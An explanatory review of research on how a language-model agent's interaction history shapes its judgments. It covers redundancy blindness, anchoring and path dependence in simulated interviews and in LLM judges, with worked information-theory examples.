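# How a language model's earlier interactions change its judgment and choice of new information

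## When should past information change the value of new information?

A language model works as an agent when a program runs it in a loop, where it picks an action, reads the result and picks again. The action may be a question to a person, a web search or a laboratory experiment. Before each new choice, the model normally reads a record of its earlier actions, their results and its own comments on them. This record is the interaction history, and it has to fit into the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Without a history, the agent would keep asking the same question. The history lets it build on what it has learned, but can also distort its judgment. For example, an early verdict may bias later ones, or the agent may treat a fact as new the third time it appears.

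An agent is interviewing an applicant for an engineering job, and she has told it that she worked with databases for five years. The agent could now ask whether she would relocate, whether she knows Python, or whether she prefers coffee to tea. Each of these is a candidate, meaning a piece of information the agent could pursue next. Documents and experiments can also be candidates. The agent scores every candidate, asks about the one with the highest score, adds the answer to the history and repeats the process. If it learns that she once worked at NASA, new candidates appear, such as her role there and the mission she worked on.

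De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, from which the NASA and coffee examples come, write the agent's judgment as

s(h | o, H)

where h is the candidate, o the objective ("learn whether this person suits the job") and H the history. The bar means "given". The agent then selects the h with the largest score. To get the number, De Lima and Yang ask the model whether the candidate is worth pursuing, allow it to answer Yes, No or Uncertain, and take the probability that the model gives to Yes. The notation leaves open what the model should reward, so relevance, novelty and usefulness all end up in one figure. Nor is there a common unit. A 0.9 from one model and a 0.7 from another do not show that the first model values the candidate more, and comparisons have to stay within a model.

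### Bits and worth

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures information in bits. A yes/no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy, and a question whose answer is already certain has none. The entropy of a belief is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible answers. The information gain of an observation is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

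Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply this to agents that retrieve documents in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. They describe what the agent knows as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible answer given everything the agent has observed. They show that for an ideal reasoner, the expected gain of an action is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the result is independent of the answer given the current belief. Because that belief depends on earlier observations, the same document can provide one bit of information at the second step and none at the ninth. Real models fall short of the ideal, and Hu and colleagues allow for misleading documents that leave a model less certain.

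Bits do not measure worth, however. The applicant's answer on relocation and her answer on coffee can each supply one bit, and a recruiter cares about only one of them. Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966 captures the difference by tying information to a decision. The value of a piece of information is the expected payoff of the best action after learning it, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for agents that can put questions to a user:

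VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(belief after answer y) − V(belief now)

Here q is the question, y ranges over its possible answers, and V is the expected payoff of the best action under a given belief. The agent asks only if the question's value outweighs the bother to the user. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right disease 10, so the same improvement in the chance of a correct guess was worth ten times as much in the medical game. The coffee question has zero value under this rule because neither answer changes whom the recruiter hires.

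The rule needs a decision with known payoffs, and De Lima and Yang object that open-ended interviews often lack one. A journalist or an oral historian does not know in advance how the answers will be used. A fixed checklist would not help either, because it would miss NASA, so they rely on the model's own judgment of what is worth pursuing. The objection seems right, but without payoffs nobody can calculate the correct score for a candidate.

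### One report, a second report and a copy

The effect of history is easiest to see in a small numerical example. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the applicant has ever led a team, and initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. A former colleague writes a reference that has a 90% chance of being right.

| Report | Expected gain | Belief in "yes" if every report so far says yes |
|---|---|---|
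| First report | 0.53 bits | 0.90 |
| Second report, independent | 0.21 bits | 0.988 |
| Second report, a copy of the first | 0 bits | 0.90 |

The first report takes the belief from 50:50 to 90:10, one way or the other. A 90:10 belief has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and 1 − 0.47 gives 0.53. A second colleague, equally reliable and judging independently, will agree with the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement lifts the belief to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.988. Disagreement, with probability 0.18, puts it back at 0.5. The average entropy left over is about 0.26 bits, so the second report yields 0.47 − 0.26 = 0.21. (The average of the two possible beliefs is still 0.90. A rational agent cannot expect in advance to become more convinced, which gives researchers a separate test of how agents change their minds.)

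The second colleague's report would have been worth 0.53 bits had it come first. After hearing the first report, the agent should value the second at less than half that, and a copy of the first at nothing. Earlier information can also raise the value of new information. If the two colleagues disagree, the agent is back at 50:50 and a third report is again worth 0.53 bits. If they agree, a third report is worth only about 0.03 bits.

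The discount can be quite different when a report is valued by its effect on a decision. If the agent only has to guess the fact, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second report is worth nothing, even if it is independent. If the reports agree, the guess stays the same, and if they disagree, both answers are equally likely, so the overall chance of being right stays at 0.90. Suppose instead that a good hire is worth 1, a bad hire −5 and a rejection 0, and that only someone who has led a team makes a good hire. After one favourable report, hiring has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An agent that waits and hires only if an independent second report agrees can expect 0.76, so that report is worth 0.36, while a copy of the first is still worth zero.

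*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) defines a report as redundant if it adds no information about the fact, given the reports already in hand. Bara proves that wording alone cannot show whether a report is redundant. After two "yes" reports, the agent's confidence should be 0.90 if one is a copy of the other and 0.988 if they are independent. The text is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the text must be off by at least 0.044 in one of them. A useful history therefore has to record where each report came from.

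Treating repeated readings of the same source as independent can produce far too much confidence. Bara had a small model of Anthropic's Haiku class estimate a fictional company's revenue from the same memo up to 32 times, then pooled the estimates with a formula that assumed independence. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true figure 94% of the time with one reading and 26% with 32.

Many repeated reports provide some new evidence, but less than an independent report would. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. If he bought a different paper that relied on the same wire report, he would learn something, but less than from an independent story. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how much such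 partly independent reports should count. In their set-up, each report is right 65% of the time, and several reports pass on what one source says, each with its own chance of error. When the correctness of two such reports has a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report counts for about half as much as an independent one, and the third report counts for less than a fifth as much. At a correlation of 0.6, these figures fall to about a quarter and 3%.

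An agent's history probably contains many such partial repeats, because the agent keeps using the same tools. Kawada and Kellis (2026) warn in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that three agents that share a model family, document collection or upstream tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

### Anchoring, path dependence and redundancy blindness

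Anchoring occurs when an earlier number, verdict or choice influences a later judgment more than the evidence behind it warrants. Suppose the agent notes "4 out of 10" after a job applicant's hesitant answer about databases, and she then gives a good answer about why she is changing jobs. The agent has anchored if the 4 lowers its rating of the second answer. If the second question had also been about databases, the hesitant answer would have been relevant evidence, and reading the second answer more sceptically might have been sound.

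Path dependence occurs when early choices change which options appear or get chosen later, so that similar starts lead to different results. In De Lima and Yang's simulated interviews, each pick sets the topic that supplies most of the next options, and a random draw breaks ties. Two runs with the same applicant could diverge because of such a draw, and the interviewer might learn about NASA in only one of them. Path dependence is not a fault in itself, since good interviewers follow up on answers. It becomes a fault when something trivial decides the path and the agent never returns to the options it passed over.

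Redundancy blindness is the failure to lower the value of information that repeats what the agent already holds. The agent may not recognise the repeat, or it may recognise it but not discount it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of duplicated news, has an example of each. A text-similarity detector never recognised an article once a language model had rewritten it, and two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted reports despite a note that the reports shared a source. Bara's experiments also suggest that similarity methods can fail at recognition. Changing how alike the reports looked shifted one such method's count of distinct groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04.

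Better records of where a report came from can help an agent that misses repeats, but they do little for one that sees the label and counts the report anyway. These experiments concern the weight an agent gives a report after it arrives. An agent that over-counts copies on arrival has reason to over-value them beforehand, but the experiments don't test whether it does.

### Scoring with and without the history

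The basic test is simple. Researchers score the same candidate twice, once with the history and once in a fresh context, a new conversation that contains the current item and the instructions but no earlier turns. The effect of the history is

s(h | o, H) − s(h | o, no history)

with the model, the candidate and the objective held fixed. De Lima and Yang run this comparison at every step of their simulated interviews.

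A difference alone does not show bias. If the candidate report is a copy of something the applicant has already confirmed, a fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.1 may be appropriate, and no change would be a mistake. The worked example can't show how large the fall should be, because a probability of "Yes" does not measure information in bits. It is easier to defend a ranking of the falls. Other things equal, the fall should be largest for a copy, smaller for a partly dependent report, and smallest for an independent one.

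Besides evidence, the history adds length to the prompt and includes the agent's own earlier verdicts. To isolate anchoring, a researcher can keep the evidence fixed and change only the verdict, so that the same answer is followed by "4 out of 10" in one history and "8 out of 10" in the other. If the number was arbitrary, the evidence doesn't justify any difference between the resulting scores.

When researchers build the whole problem themselves, they can calculate the right answer. Shao and colleagues did this in October 2026 for 2,976 small problems, telling the models exactly how the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source only once. Both followed the instruction exactly, and their answers got worse wherever a source's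 reports carried some independent information. Without the exact answer, an observer would have seen two models firmly discounting reports from a shared source, and might well have approved. Claude Haiku 5.5 discounted too little. It gave three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones instead of 1, and in that case the same instruction helped.

The near-perfect scores came on problems that disclosed all the relevant information, which few real tasks do. On a subset of 998 problems, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words but withheld the figures, and Opus and Sol matched the full-information answer in only 319 and 435 cases, respectively. The models no longer had the numbers they needed to work out that answer, so these results don't simply show a failure of reasoning.

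Hu and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared a model's answers with and without a retrieved document. Entropy can drop even when the model becomes confidently wrong, so for training they rewarded a rise in the probability of the correct answer instead. This reward requires a known correct answer, which an interview doesn't have.

Even a justified change in a question's score may not change what the agent does. Suppose the history lowers the score of the Python question from 0.95 to 0.70 because the applicant has already mentioned Python, and every other question scores below 0.60. The agent still asks about Python because that question has the highest score. If another question had scored 0.72, the same drop would have led the agent to ask that one instead.

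## Do models mark down and skip information they already have?

In October 2026, De Lima and Yang tested whether seeing a history of earlier interactions makes a model give lower scores to information it already has, and whether the lower scores then change what it asks about. They had language models run a simulated interview. Some models scored repeated information much lower and then avoided it. Others did neither, and two of these chose repeated information noticeably more often when they could see the history than when they couldn't. In the models that did lower their scores, the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers deleted one sentence from the prompt.

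### The simulated interview

The interviewer's job was to learn a person's views on controversial topics. De Lima and Yang took the possible views from IBM-Rank-30k, a dataset of 30,497 short arguments introduced in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019). People wrote the arguments, which cover 71 topics such as school uniforms and compulsory voting, and ten annotators judged whether each one was fit to use in a speech. The dataset suits a test of repetition because contributors often made the same point in different words. For example, one argument calls social media "an outlet for bullying", and another says that people can use it to bully.

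At each step, a program draws seven arguments, the model scores them one at a time, and the interview asks about the one with the highest score. The interviewee then either confirms that argument or fails to confirm it, with a 50% chance of each, regardless of which argument it is. The program adds the argument and the outcome to the history, removes the argument from the pool and draws seven again, possibly including some the model didn't choose earlier. Nobody writes any questions or answers, so choosing an argument counts as asking about it. This leaves out much of what makes interviews hard, but every model faces the same pool of arguments under the same selection rule, so systematic differences between interviews come from the scores.

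For each model, De Lima and Yang ran 100 interviews with each of three random seeds (starting values for the program's random draws). Each interview had 100 steps, for a total of 30,000 steps per model.

The researchers tested eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nine come from three families: Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 72 billion) and Mistral (Ministral with 8 and 14 billion, and Mistral Small with 24 billion). The other two are Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4 12B. Open weights let the researchers read the probability of "Yes" without having the model write anything.

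Before any history was added, the models often disagreed when scoring 142 arguments under each of the 71 topics. One argument was that a multi-party system could make majorities harder to reach. Under the topic "We should oppose collectivism", it scored at least 0.97 with Gemma and two of the Llama models, and zero with all three Qwen models. The correlation between two models' scores mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.6. Two interviewers running on different models could therefore ask different first questions, before either has a history.

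### What history did to the scores

At every step of the interviews, De Lima and Yang had the language model score the seven candidates both with and without the history. A separate text-similarity model compared each candidate with the views already in the history. They treated candidates with a similarity above 0.7 as highly similar, or near-repeats. The selection rule did not use this similarity, so only the language model's own score could keep a near-repeat from being selected.

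They published these scores for five models. Each cell below gives the average score without history, then with it. The ranges in the last column cover cases with confirmed and unconfirmed earlier views.

| Model | Near-repeat of a confirmed view | Near-repeat of an unconfirmed view | Less similar candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.952 → 0.961 | 0.946 → 0.945 | 0.67 → 0.47–0.49 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.823 → 0.257 | 0.833 → 0.649 | 0.62 → 0.43–0.48 |
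| Ministral 8B | 0.631 → 0.736 | 0.635 → 0.739 | 0.59–0.60 → 0.66–0.68 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.865 → 0.634 | 0.864 → 0.718 | 0.84 → 0.72–0.74 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.931 → 0.708 | 0.934 → 0.844 | 0.92 → 0.83–0.86 |

Qwen 14B, Ministral 14B and Mistral 24B got the order right. The scores they gave fell most for near-repeats of views the interviewee had already confirmed.

The last column matters because history also lowered these models' scores for arguments that were not close to anything in it. Some of that drop may be sound, since a fifth argument about school uniforms probably tells an interviewer less than the first. Only the extra drop for near-repeats shows sensitivity to repetition itself. It is about 0.4 for Qwen 14B and between 0.12 and 0.16 for Ministral 14B and Mistral 24B, well below their raw falls of 0.23 and 0.22.

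Scores for near-repeats of unconfirmed views fell about as much as scores for less similar candidates, so the models seem to have considered both whether a candidate resembled an earlier one and whether the earlier one had received a yes. The right score for these near-repeats is less clear, because "not confirmed" doesn't mean that the person disagrees, and asking again in other words might get an answer. The prompt adds to the uncertainty because it asks whether "the response" provides valuable information, as if the interviewee had just made the argument, although the model is supposed to be choosing what to ask. On that reading, a high score makes sense, because it is new information when someone volunteers a view they had not confirmed before.

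History lowered Qwen 7B's scores for less similar arguments by almost 0.2 but left near-repeats at about 0.95, which is nearly the opposite of what an interviewer would want. History raised Ministral 8B's scores for all three groups, with the largest increase for near-repeats.

### Recognising a repeat and discounting it

The prompt contained the model's objective, the current topic, a list of the information it had already gathered, and then the question about valuable information. After the question was the sentence "Repeated information makes it less valuable." The prompt included no definition of repetition or indication of how much less valuable a repeat should be.

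De Lima and Yang then deleted that sentence and kept the rest, so the history still listed the earlier views and marked which ones the interviewee had confirmed. Qwen 14B now gave near-repeats of confirmed views an average of 0.899 without history and 0.887 with it, a drop of 0.01 instead of 0.57. With history, the average rose slightly for Ministral 14B, from 0.877 to 0.915, and for Mistral 24B, from 0.950 to 0.962.

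These three models showed redundancy blindness because they failed to discount repeats, though they could evidently recognise many of them. With the sentence in place, they scored near-repeats of confirmed views well below near-repeats of unconfirmed ones, which required matching a candidate to an entry in the list and reading that entry's label. Without the sentence, anything they recognised had little effect on the score.

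The models' answers are defensible, because a person who repeats an opinion is still providing information about their views, and the shorter prompt includes no question about whether the information is *new*. They are still a problem for anyone building an agent, since a developer might well write a prompt like this one. It already contains an objective and a list of information "already gathered", and a human interviewer given the same prompt wouldn't need to be told that repetition is a waste of time.

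The results give less evidence about why Qwen 7B and Ministral 8B failed. They may have missed the repeats, or they may have recognised them and not applied the instruction. The experiment didn't ask the models directly whether a candidate repeated something in the list, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Ministral 8B may have taken the instruction as a general reason to say "Yes" less often. With no history in the prompt, and so nothing to repeat, its scores for near-repeats averaged 0.940 without the instruction and 0.631 with it. The two prompts could have led to interviews with different candidates, so the size of that gap is only suggestive.

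### From a lower score to a different question

As with the Python question earlier, a drop in a candidate's score changes the choice only if it exceeds the candidate's lead over the next-best option, so a small drop is enough when the scores are close. Suppose a paraphrase of a confirmed view about school uniforms would score 0.93 without history, and an argument about compulsory voting scores 0.90. If history lowers the paraphrase's score by 0.04, to 0.89, the interviewer asks about voting. History can also improve a near-repeat's position relative to other candidates without raising its score, if it lowers their scores more.

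De Lima and Yang also tested whether the effect carried over to what models chose, using ten of the models and leaving out Qwen 72B. The middle columns below show how often a model picked a near-repeat of a confirmed view when one was among the seven candidates. Random choice would pick any given candidate 14.3% of the time. The last column gives the average number of different topics per interview.

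| Model | Picked without history | Picked with history | Topics per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 33.0% | 31.5% | 27.2 |
| Llama 8B | 25.1% | 20.1% | 36.5 |
| Llama 70B | 21.6% | 3.3% | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 28.0% | 28.7% | 43.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 21.1% | 4.2% | 44.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 18.4% | 23.0% | 34.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 18.0% | 5.3% | 42.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 16.7% | 4.9% | 39.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 34.4% | 46.7% | 23.4 |
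| Gemma 12B | 11.3% | 6.6% | 26.2 |

Without history, every model except Gemma picked near-repeats more often than chance. A likely reason is that a near-repeat resembles an argument that has already won a round, and whatever made that argument score well, such as a clear point or a topic the model favours, tends to carry over to its paraphrase. The scores fit this explanation, since near-repeats scored higher than less similar candidates in all five models with published scores, even when the history was hidden. An agent with no memory would therefore repeat itself more often than chance, because its preferences would keep leading it back to things it has already asked.

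With history, Llama 70B, Qwen 14B, Ministral 14B and Mistral 24B picked near-repeats far less often than chance. The size of a model's score drop poorly predicted the size of this effect. Ministral 14B's average score for near-repeats fell less than half as far as Qwen 14B's, yet the two models picked them at similar rates, 5.3% and 4.2%. With seven candidates, another one usually scores nearly as high, so a moderate drop is enough to keep a near-repeat from being picked.

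By contrast, showing Phi-4-mini the history raised the share of near-repeats it picked from 34.4% to 46.7%, which is more than three times the chance rate. Phi's scores for near-repeats have not been published, so it could have scored the repeats higher or the alternatives lower. Ministral 8B also picked repeats more often, which matches the rise in its scores. The history made both models' interviews more repetitive, even though the prompt warned against repetition.

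Larger models did better within each family, but this is weak evidence that size is the cause. The selection results include three families with two or three models each, and the models in a family can differ in version as well as size. For example, the three Llama models come from releases 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

### How much of the path comes from the model

The simulated interview is path dependent by design. After the first question, four of the seven candidates come from the topic the interviewer asked about last, and the other three come from three different topics, whether or not the interviewee confirmed the last view. An interviewer who chose at random would therefore change topic 42.9% of the time. When De Lima and Yang ran the simulation with random choice, it changed topic at 42.3% of steps and covered 32.9 topics per interview. The follow-up questions in those interviews result entirely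 from how the program selects candidates, so a model's own contribution must be measured against that baseline.

Seven of the eleven models changed topic more often than random choice would, and others did so less often. Phi-4-mini changed topic at only 29.5% of steps and Qwen 14B at 56.0%, so over 100 questions Qwen 14B covered almost twice as many topics as Phi-4-mini.

The table above shows that a model that switches topics often does not necessarily avoid repeats. Qwen 7B covered nearly as many topics as Qwen 14B but picked near-repeats at twice the chance rate. Gemma stayed on its topics for longer than random choice would, yet picked few near-repeats. Someone who judged these interviewers by topic variety would rate Qwen 7B highly and miss its tendency to repeat questions.

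The random baseline separates the effect of the program from the effect of the model's scores, but it doesn't show how much of those scores is due to history. A model may return to a topic because it would favour arguments on that topic regardless of history. The comparison with and without history doesn't settle this either, because it only rescores the candidates at each step of an interview that has already happened. Measuring how much history changes an interview's course would require running whole interviews with the history hidden and seeing where they end up. It would also help to start many interviews from the same first question and measure how far they diverge. The published figures are averages over interviews, which can look stable even if individual interviews differ greatly.

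The program also explains part of why interviews covered more topics when De Lima and Yang raised the number of candidates from three to thirteen. The count rose from 35.4 to 48.2 for Qwen 14B, from 29.7 to 40.0 for Llama 8B and from 26.7 to 35.2 for Ministral 8B. The last topic fills two of three slots in the smallest set but only seven of thirteen in the largest, so even random choice would switch topics more often with thirteen candidates. By a rough calculation, random choice would cover about 27 topics with three candidates and 34 with thirteen. That difference would account for more than half of each model's increase.

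### Limits of the experiment

None of the eleven models is a frontier model, and none could reason before answering, because the researchers read the score straight from the prompt. Many current agents write out their reasoning first. A model that notes "they already told me this" might discount a repeat that it wouldn't discount if it answered immediately. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

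The histories were also short and separated by topic. When a model scored an argument about school uniforms, it saw only the earlier views on school uniforms. Interviews covered between 23 and 45 topics in 100 steps, so an average topic had about two to four entries by the end. Finding a paraphrase in such a short list is easier than noticing a repeated search after hundreds of mixed steps, and the model could not have noticed a repeat from another topic.

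Some results depend on the choice of answer words. De Lima and Yang replaced "Yes" and "No" with "Valuable" and "Not valuable" and rescored the same candidates. The two rankings agreed well for nine of ten models, with average correlations above 0.70, but Gemma's average was 0.459. When they reran the interviews with the new words, Qwen 7B hardly changed, but Ministral 8B went from switching topic at 41.3% of steps, slightly less than random choice, to 66.6%, far more than random choice. Including the "Uncertain" option also affected the scores in one example about homeopathy, raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.17 to 0.53, although "Uncertain" itself received only 0.01. These checks cover rankings, scores without history and topic switching, so it remains unknown whether models would still mark down near-repeats with different answer words.

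The 0.7 threshold may also be too low, since pairs just above it may be related without being repeats. The published examples are the ten closest pairs from Qwen 14B's interviews, which have similarities of 0.94 and above and clearly reword the same points. If the near-repeat group contains many pairs that are only related, its average score of 0.634 could combine heavy discounting of true repeats with justified interest in the rest.

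The simulated interviewee answers each question with a fresh coin toss, so it can confirm that the vow of celibacy is outdated and then fail to confirm the same sentence with its clauses swapped. A paraphrased question therefore yields one full bit, as much as any other question. Skipping repeats would be right in a real interview, but it gains the model nothing in this simulation. The random answers keep the results free of assumptions about how people respond, but they also mean the experiment cannot show whether interviewers who avoid repeats learn more.

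For the same reason, the drop has no correct size. Qwen 14B's 0.257 could be too low for an argument that adds a new reason to an old opinion, even though it looks better than Mistral 24B's 0.708. Shao and colleagues, who did have exact answers, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol became less accurate when they obeyed the instruction to count each source once. GPT-6 Luna obeyed it in only 165 of the 744 problems where reports from the same source made independent errors, yet the instruction brought its answers closer to the correct probabilities on average. On the same problems, the instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate, although it helped that model when the reports were copies. The markdown in the simulated interview shows that some models comply with a sentence about repetition, but not that they mark down by the right amount.

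### Evidence from newer models

The closest evidence on newer models comes from different tasks. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) directly test recognition, which the simulated interview does not. They wrote 500 fictional cases in which messages pass on records about a disputed fact, such as which cabinet holds a binder. In separate conversations, they asked 13 models which record each message came from and which claim had better support. This let them check whether a model that identified two messages as sharing a source also took that into account when judging support.

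One test compared cases in which a messenger passed on a record once with cases in which the same messenger passed it on twice. The second message adds no evidence, so it shouldn't move a model's choices in either direction. On the 300 most tightly controlled cases, the repeat shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 2.7 percentage points, close to the ideal of zero. It shifted Claude Opus 4.7's by 17.3 points, although Opus correctly answered 97.4% of the questions about where messages came from. GPT-6 Sol answered all of those questions correctly, but the repeat shifted its choices by 23.0 points in the opposite direction.

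All three models gave more weight to a second message when it came from an independent record, so they distinguish copies from independent reports to some degree. Two messengers with separate records shifted choices more than two who shared one record, by 27.0 points for Opus 4.7, 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol and 75.0 for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 still gave a plain repeat a good deal of weight, despite recognising its source. The gap between recognising a repeat and discounting it is therefore not limited to small models, at least when a model weighs evidence it has already received, though the result could differ when a model chooses what to ask next.

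Zhang and colleagues also tested instructions on three Qwen models, first adding an organised list of facts about each source, then a general rule for weighing evidence, including a warning not to count repeats as independent support. The rule increased the weight of an independent second record by 19 to 22 points in all three models, but its effect on plain repeats varied. In Qwen3.6 27B, the shift from a repeat shrank from −9.2 points to −1.6, close to the ideal of zero. In Qwen3.5 27B it grew from −12.2 to −17.2, and in Qwen3.5 9B it barely changed. Even without the rule, restating the source details in plain prose worsened Qwen3.5 27B's shift from 1.2 points to −26.2. Because the rule also covered reliability, timing and other matters, its results can't be attributed to the warning about repeats alone. They do suggest that a sentence that works for Qwen2.5 14B may overcorrect or have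 no effect in another model.

*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to a real interview. One model plays a doctor in an online consultation and writes its own questions, while another plays a patient with a detailed case history. Language model judges then check each consultation for needless repeated questions. Between 87% and 98% of consultations had none, depending on the doctor model. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and Claude Fable 5.1 all reached 98%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored lowest, but it also had more chances to repeat a question because it asked the most, about 27 per consultation compared with 13.5 for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

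Differences of a point or two mean little because the judges were inconsistent on individual cases. They scored the same consultations by Gemini 4 Argon three times and found needless repetition in about 3.6% of them each time, but they changed their verdict at least once on 6.2% of the consultations. The benchmark also wasn't run with the history hidden, so it can't show how much the history helped. Even so, the results make it unlikely that current frontier models share the habits of Qwen 7B or Phi-4-mini in a conversation of ordinary length.

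A developer can also use a separate component, rather than the scoring model, to catch repeats. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes an interviewer with a component that compares each proposed question with those already asked. Out of 3,690 proposed follow-up questions, it sent back 221, or 6.0%, for substantial overlap. Most of these asked for the same information in new words, for example "data-protection problems" where an earlier question had "privacy risks". The interviewer's first rewrite passed in 207 of the 221 cases. The 6.0% counts only the repeats that the component caught, and it can miss some, as a scoring model can. But it doesn't rely on the scoring model to mark down information it recognises. For a model like Phi-4-mini, whose picks became more repetitive when it could see its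 history, a separate check looks safer than adding another sentence to the prompt.

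## Does a run of earlier verdicts shift the next verdict?

In De Lima and Yang's simulated interviews, the history listed earlier views but never the scores the model had given them. Other agents do have their earlier verdicts in the history, because it is cheaper to have a model judge a whole list of documents, proposals or code changes in one conversation. In most models tested, the earlier part of such a conversation shifts later verdicts, though not always in the same direction. Models tend to judge an item more harshly after a strong one, but a recorded "approve" tends to make another approval more likely. Some of the newest models show only the first effect.

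### Threshold priming

Scholer and colleagues found that human assessors rated documents more highly if they had just seen documents of low relevance. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested whether language models do the same, and called the effect threshold priming. They took ten search queries, such as one about the life cycle of a flea, from a public collection in which human assessors had graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full and exact answer). A model graded every passage in a list that began with either irrelevant or highly relevant passages and always ended with passages the assessors had graded 2. Because the final passages were identical in both versions, a consistent difference in their grades had to come from the earlier passages.

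When the models graded four passages after four earlier ones, they usually gave the later passages higher grades if the earlier ones were irrelevant than if they were highly relevant. Over 20 trials per query, the difference was statistically significant for nine of the ten queries with GPT-4 and for eight with each of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. The pattern held in longer lists for every model except Llama 2 70B, which showed no overall difference when eight passages followed four. When eight followed eight, it gave slightly higher grades after highly relevant passages, but the difference was barely significant.

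Chen and colleagues never had the models grade the final passages alone, so their results don't show whether good earlier passages lowered the later grades, bad ones raised them, or both. The models could also see both the earlier passages and their own grades for them, and either could have caused the shift.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) later tried to reduce the effect by telling models to act out a personality with a high or low level of one of the Big Five traits. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on 49 queries. For each personality, they counted in how many of eight set-ups the gap in grades between the two versions was smaller than with no personality assigned. High agreeableness narrowed the gap in all eight set-ups for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was more consistent, narrowing it in six of eight for each model. These counts don't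 show how much the gap shrank. The researchers also did not test whether the grades became more accurate, and a smaller gap doesn't establish that, because a model that gave every passage the same grade would have no gap.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a similar effect in newer models. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, each in a random order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

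Part of that 6.4-point gap could appear even if the judge had no memory. Each batch contains every proposal once, so after a strong proposal appears, the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 3.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that estimates each proposal's quality separately. In that model, an acceptance still lowered the next proposal's chances with all three judges. According to the fitted model for Claude Haiku 4.5, a borderline proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after a run of rejections has about a 26% chance if the proposal just before it was accepted.

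Shuffling helps when a judge goes through the same list many times. Li and Ding prove that the item with the highest average acceptance rate will then be the best one, provided that the best item is far enough ahead of the runner-up. An agent that goes through its candidates once sees them in only one order, so it can't average out the effect of that order.

### Fresh contexts compared with slanted histories

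*AMEL* (Sid-Ali, 2026) includes the comparison with a fresh context that the threshold-priming study lacked. The name is short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments". Twelve models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered three yes/no questions: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items, some clear and some borderline.

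Each model judged each item both in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items. These earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Sid-Ali supplied the correct answers, so the models were not seeing their own mistakes. The models normally judged each item ten times under each condition, giving 84,088 responses in all.

The majority answer after a history differed from the fresh-context majority in 15.3% of comparisons. The rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. A few of these changes would happen by chance, since two sets of ten fresh answers to a borderline item can have different majorities. Chance probably explains little of the total, because about 97% of fresh answers agreed with the majority for their item.

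Earlier verdicts had the largest effect on items where a model's answers varied in a fresh context. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points on the items where its answers varied most, compared with 4.1 points on items where it always gave the same answer. A judge is therefore least reliable on borderline cases, which are often the reason for using one.

Longer histories did not clearly have a larger effect. The correlation between the number of earlier turns and the shift was −0.001. The shortest history had five turns, so the effect could have been complete after one turn or built up over five. However, when Sid-Ali measured the probability of "Yes" directly on the code items, Llama 3.2 3B's probability changed 4 points more after 50 turns than after 5 with mostly "no" histories, and 13 points more with mostly "yes" ones.

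About 7% of the responses could not be read as yes or no, often because the model wrote that the answer depended on something. Unreadable responses were more common in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), which could distort the comparison. Sid-Ali recalculated the measured effect of 0.17 standard deviations under the two most extreme assumptions about these responses and got 0.025 and 0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but the average effect could be noticeably smaller or larger than 0.17.

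### Balanced histories

Evenly split histories shifted the answers by an average of 10.1 points, almost as much as mostly "no" histories (11.3 points) and more than mostly "yes" histories (5.3 points). Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the presence of earlier verdicts, whichever way they lean.

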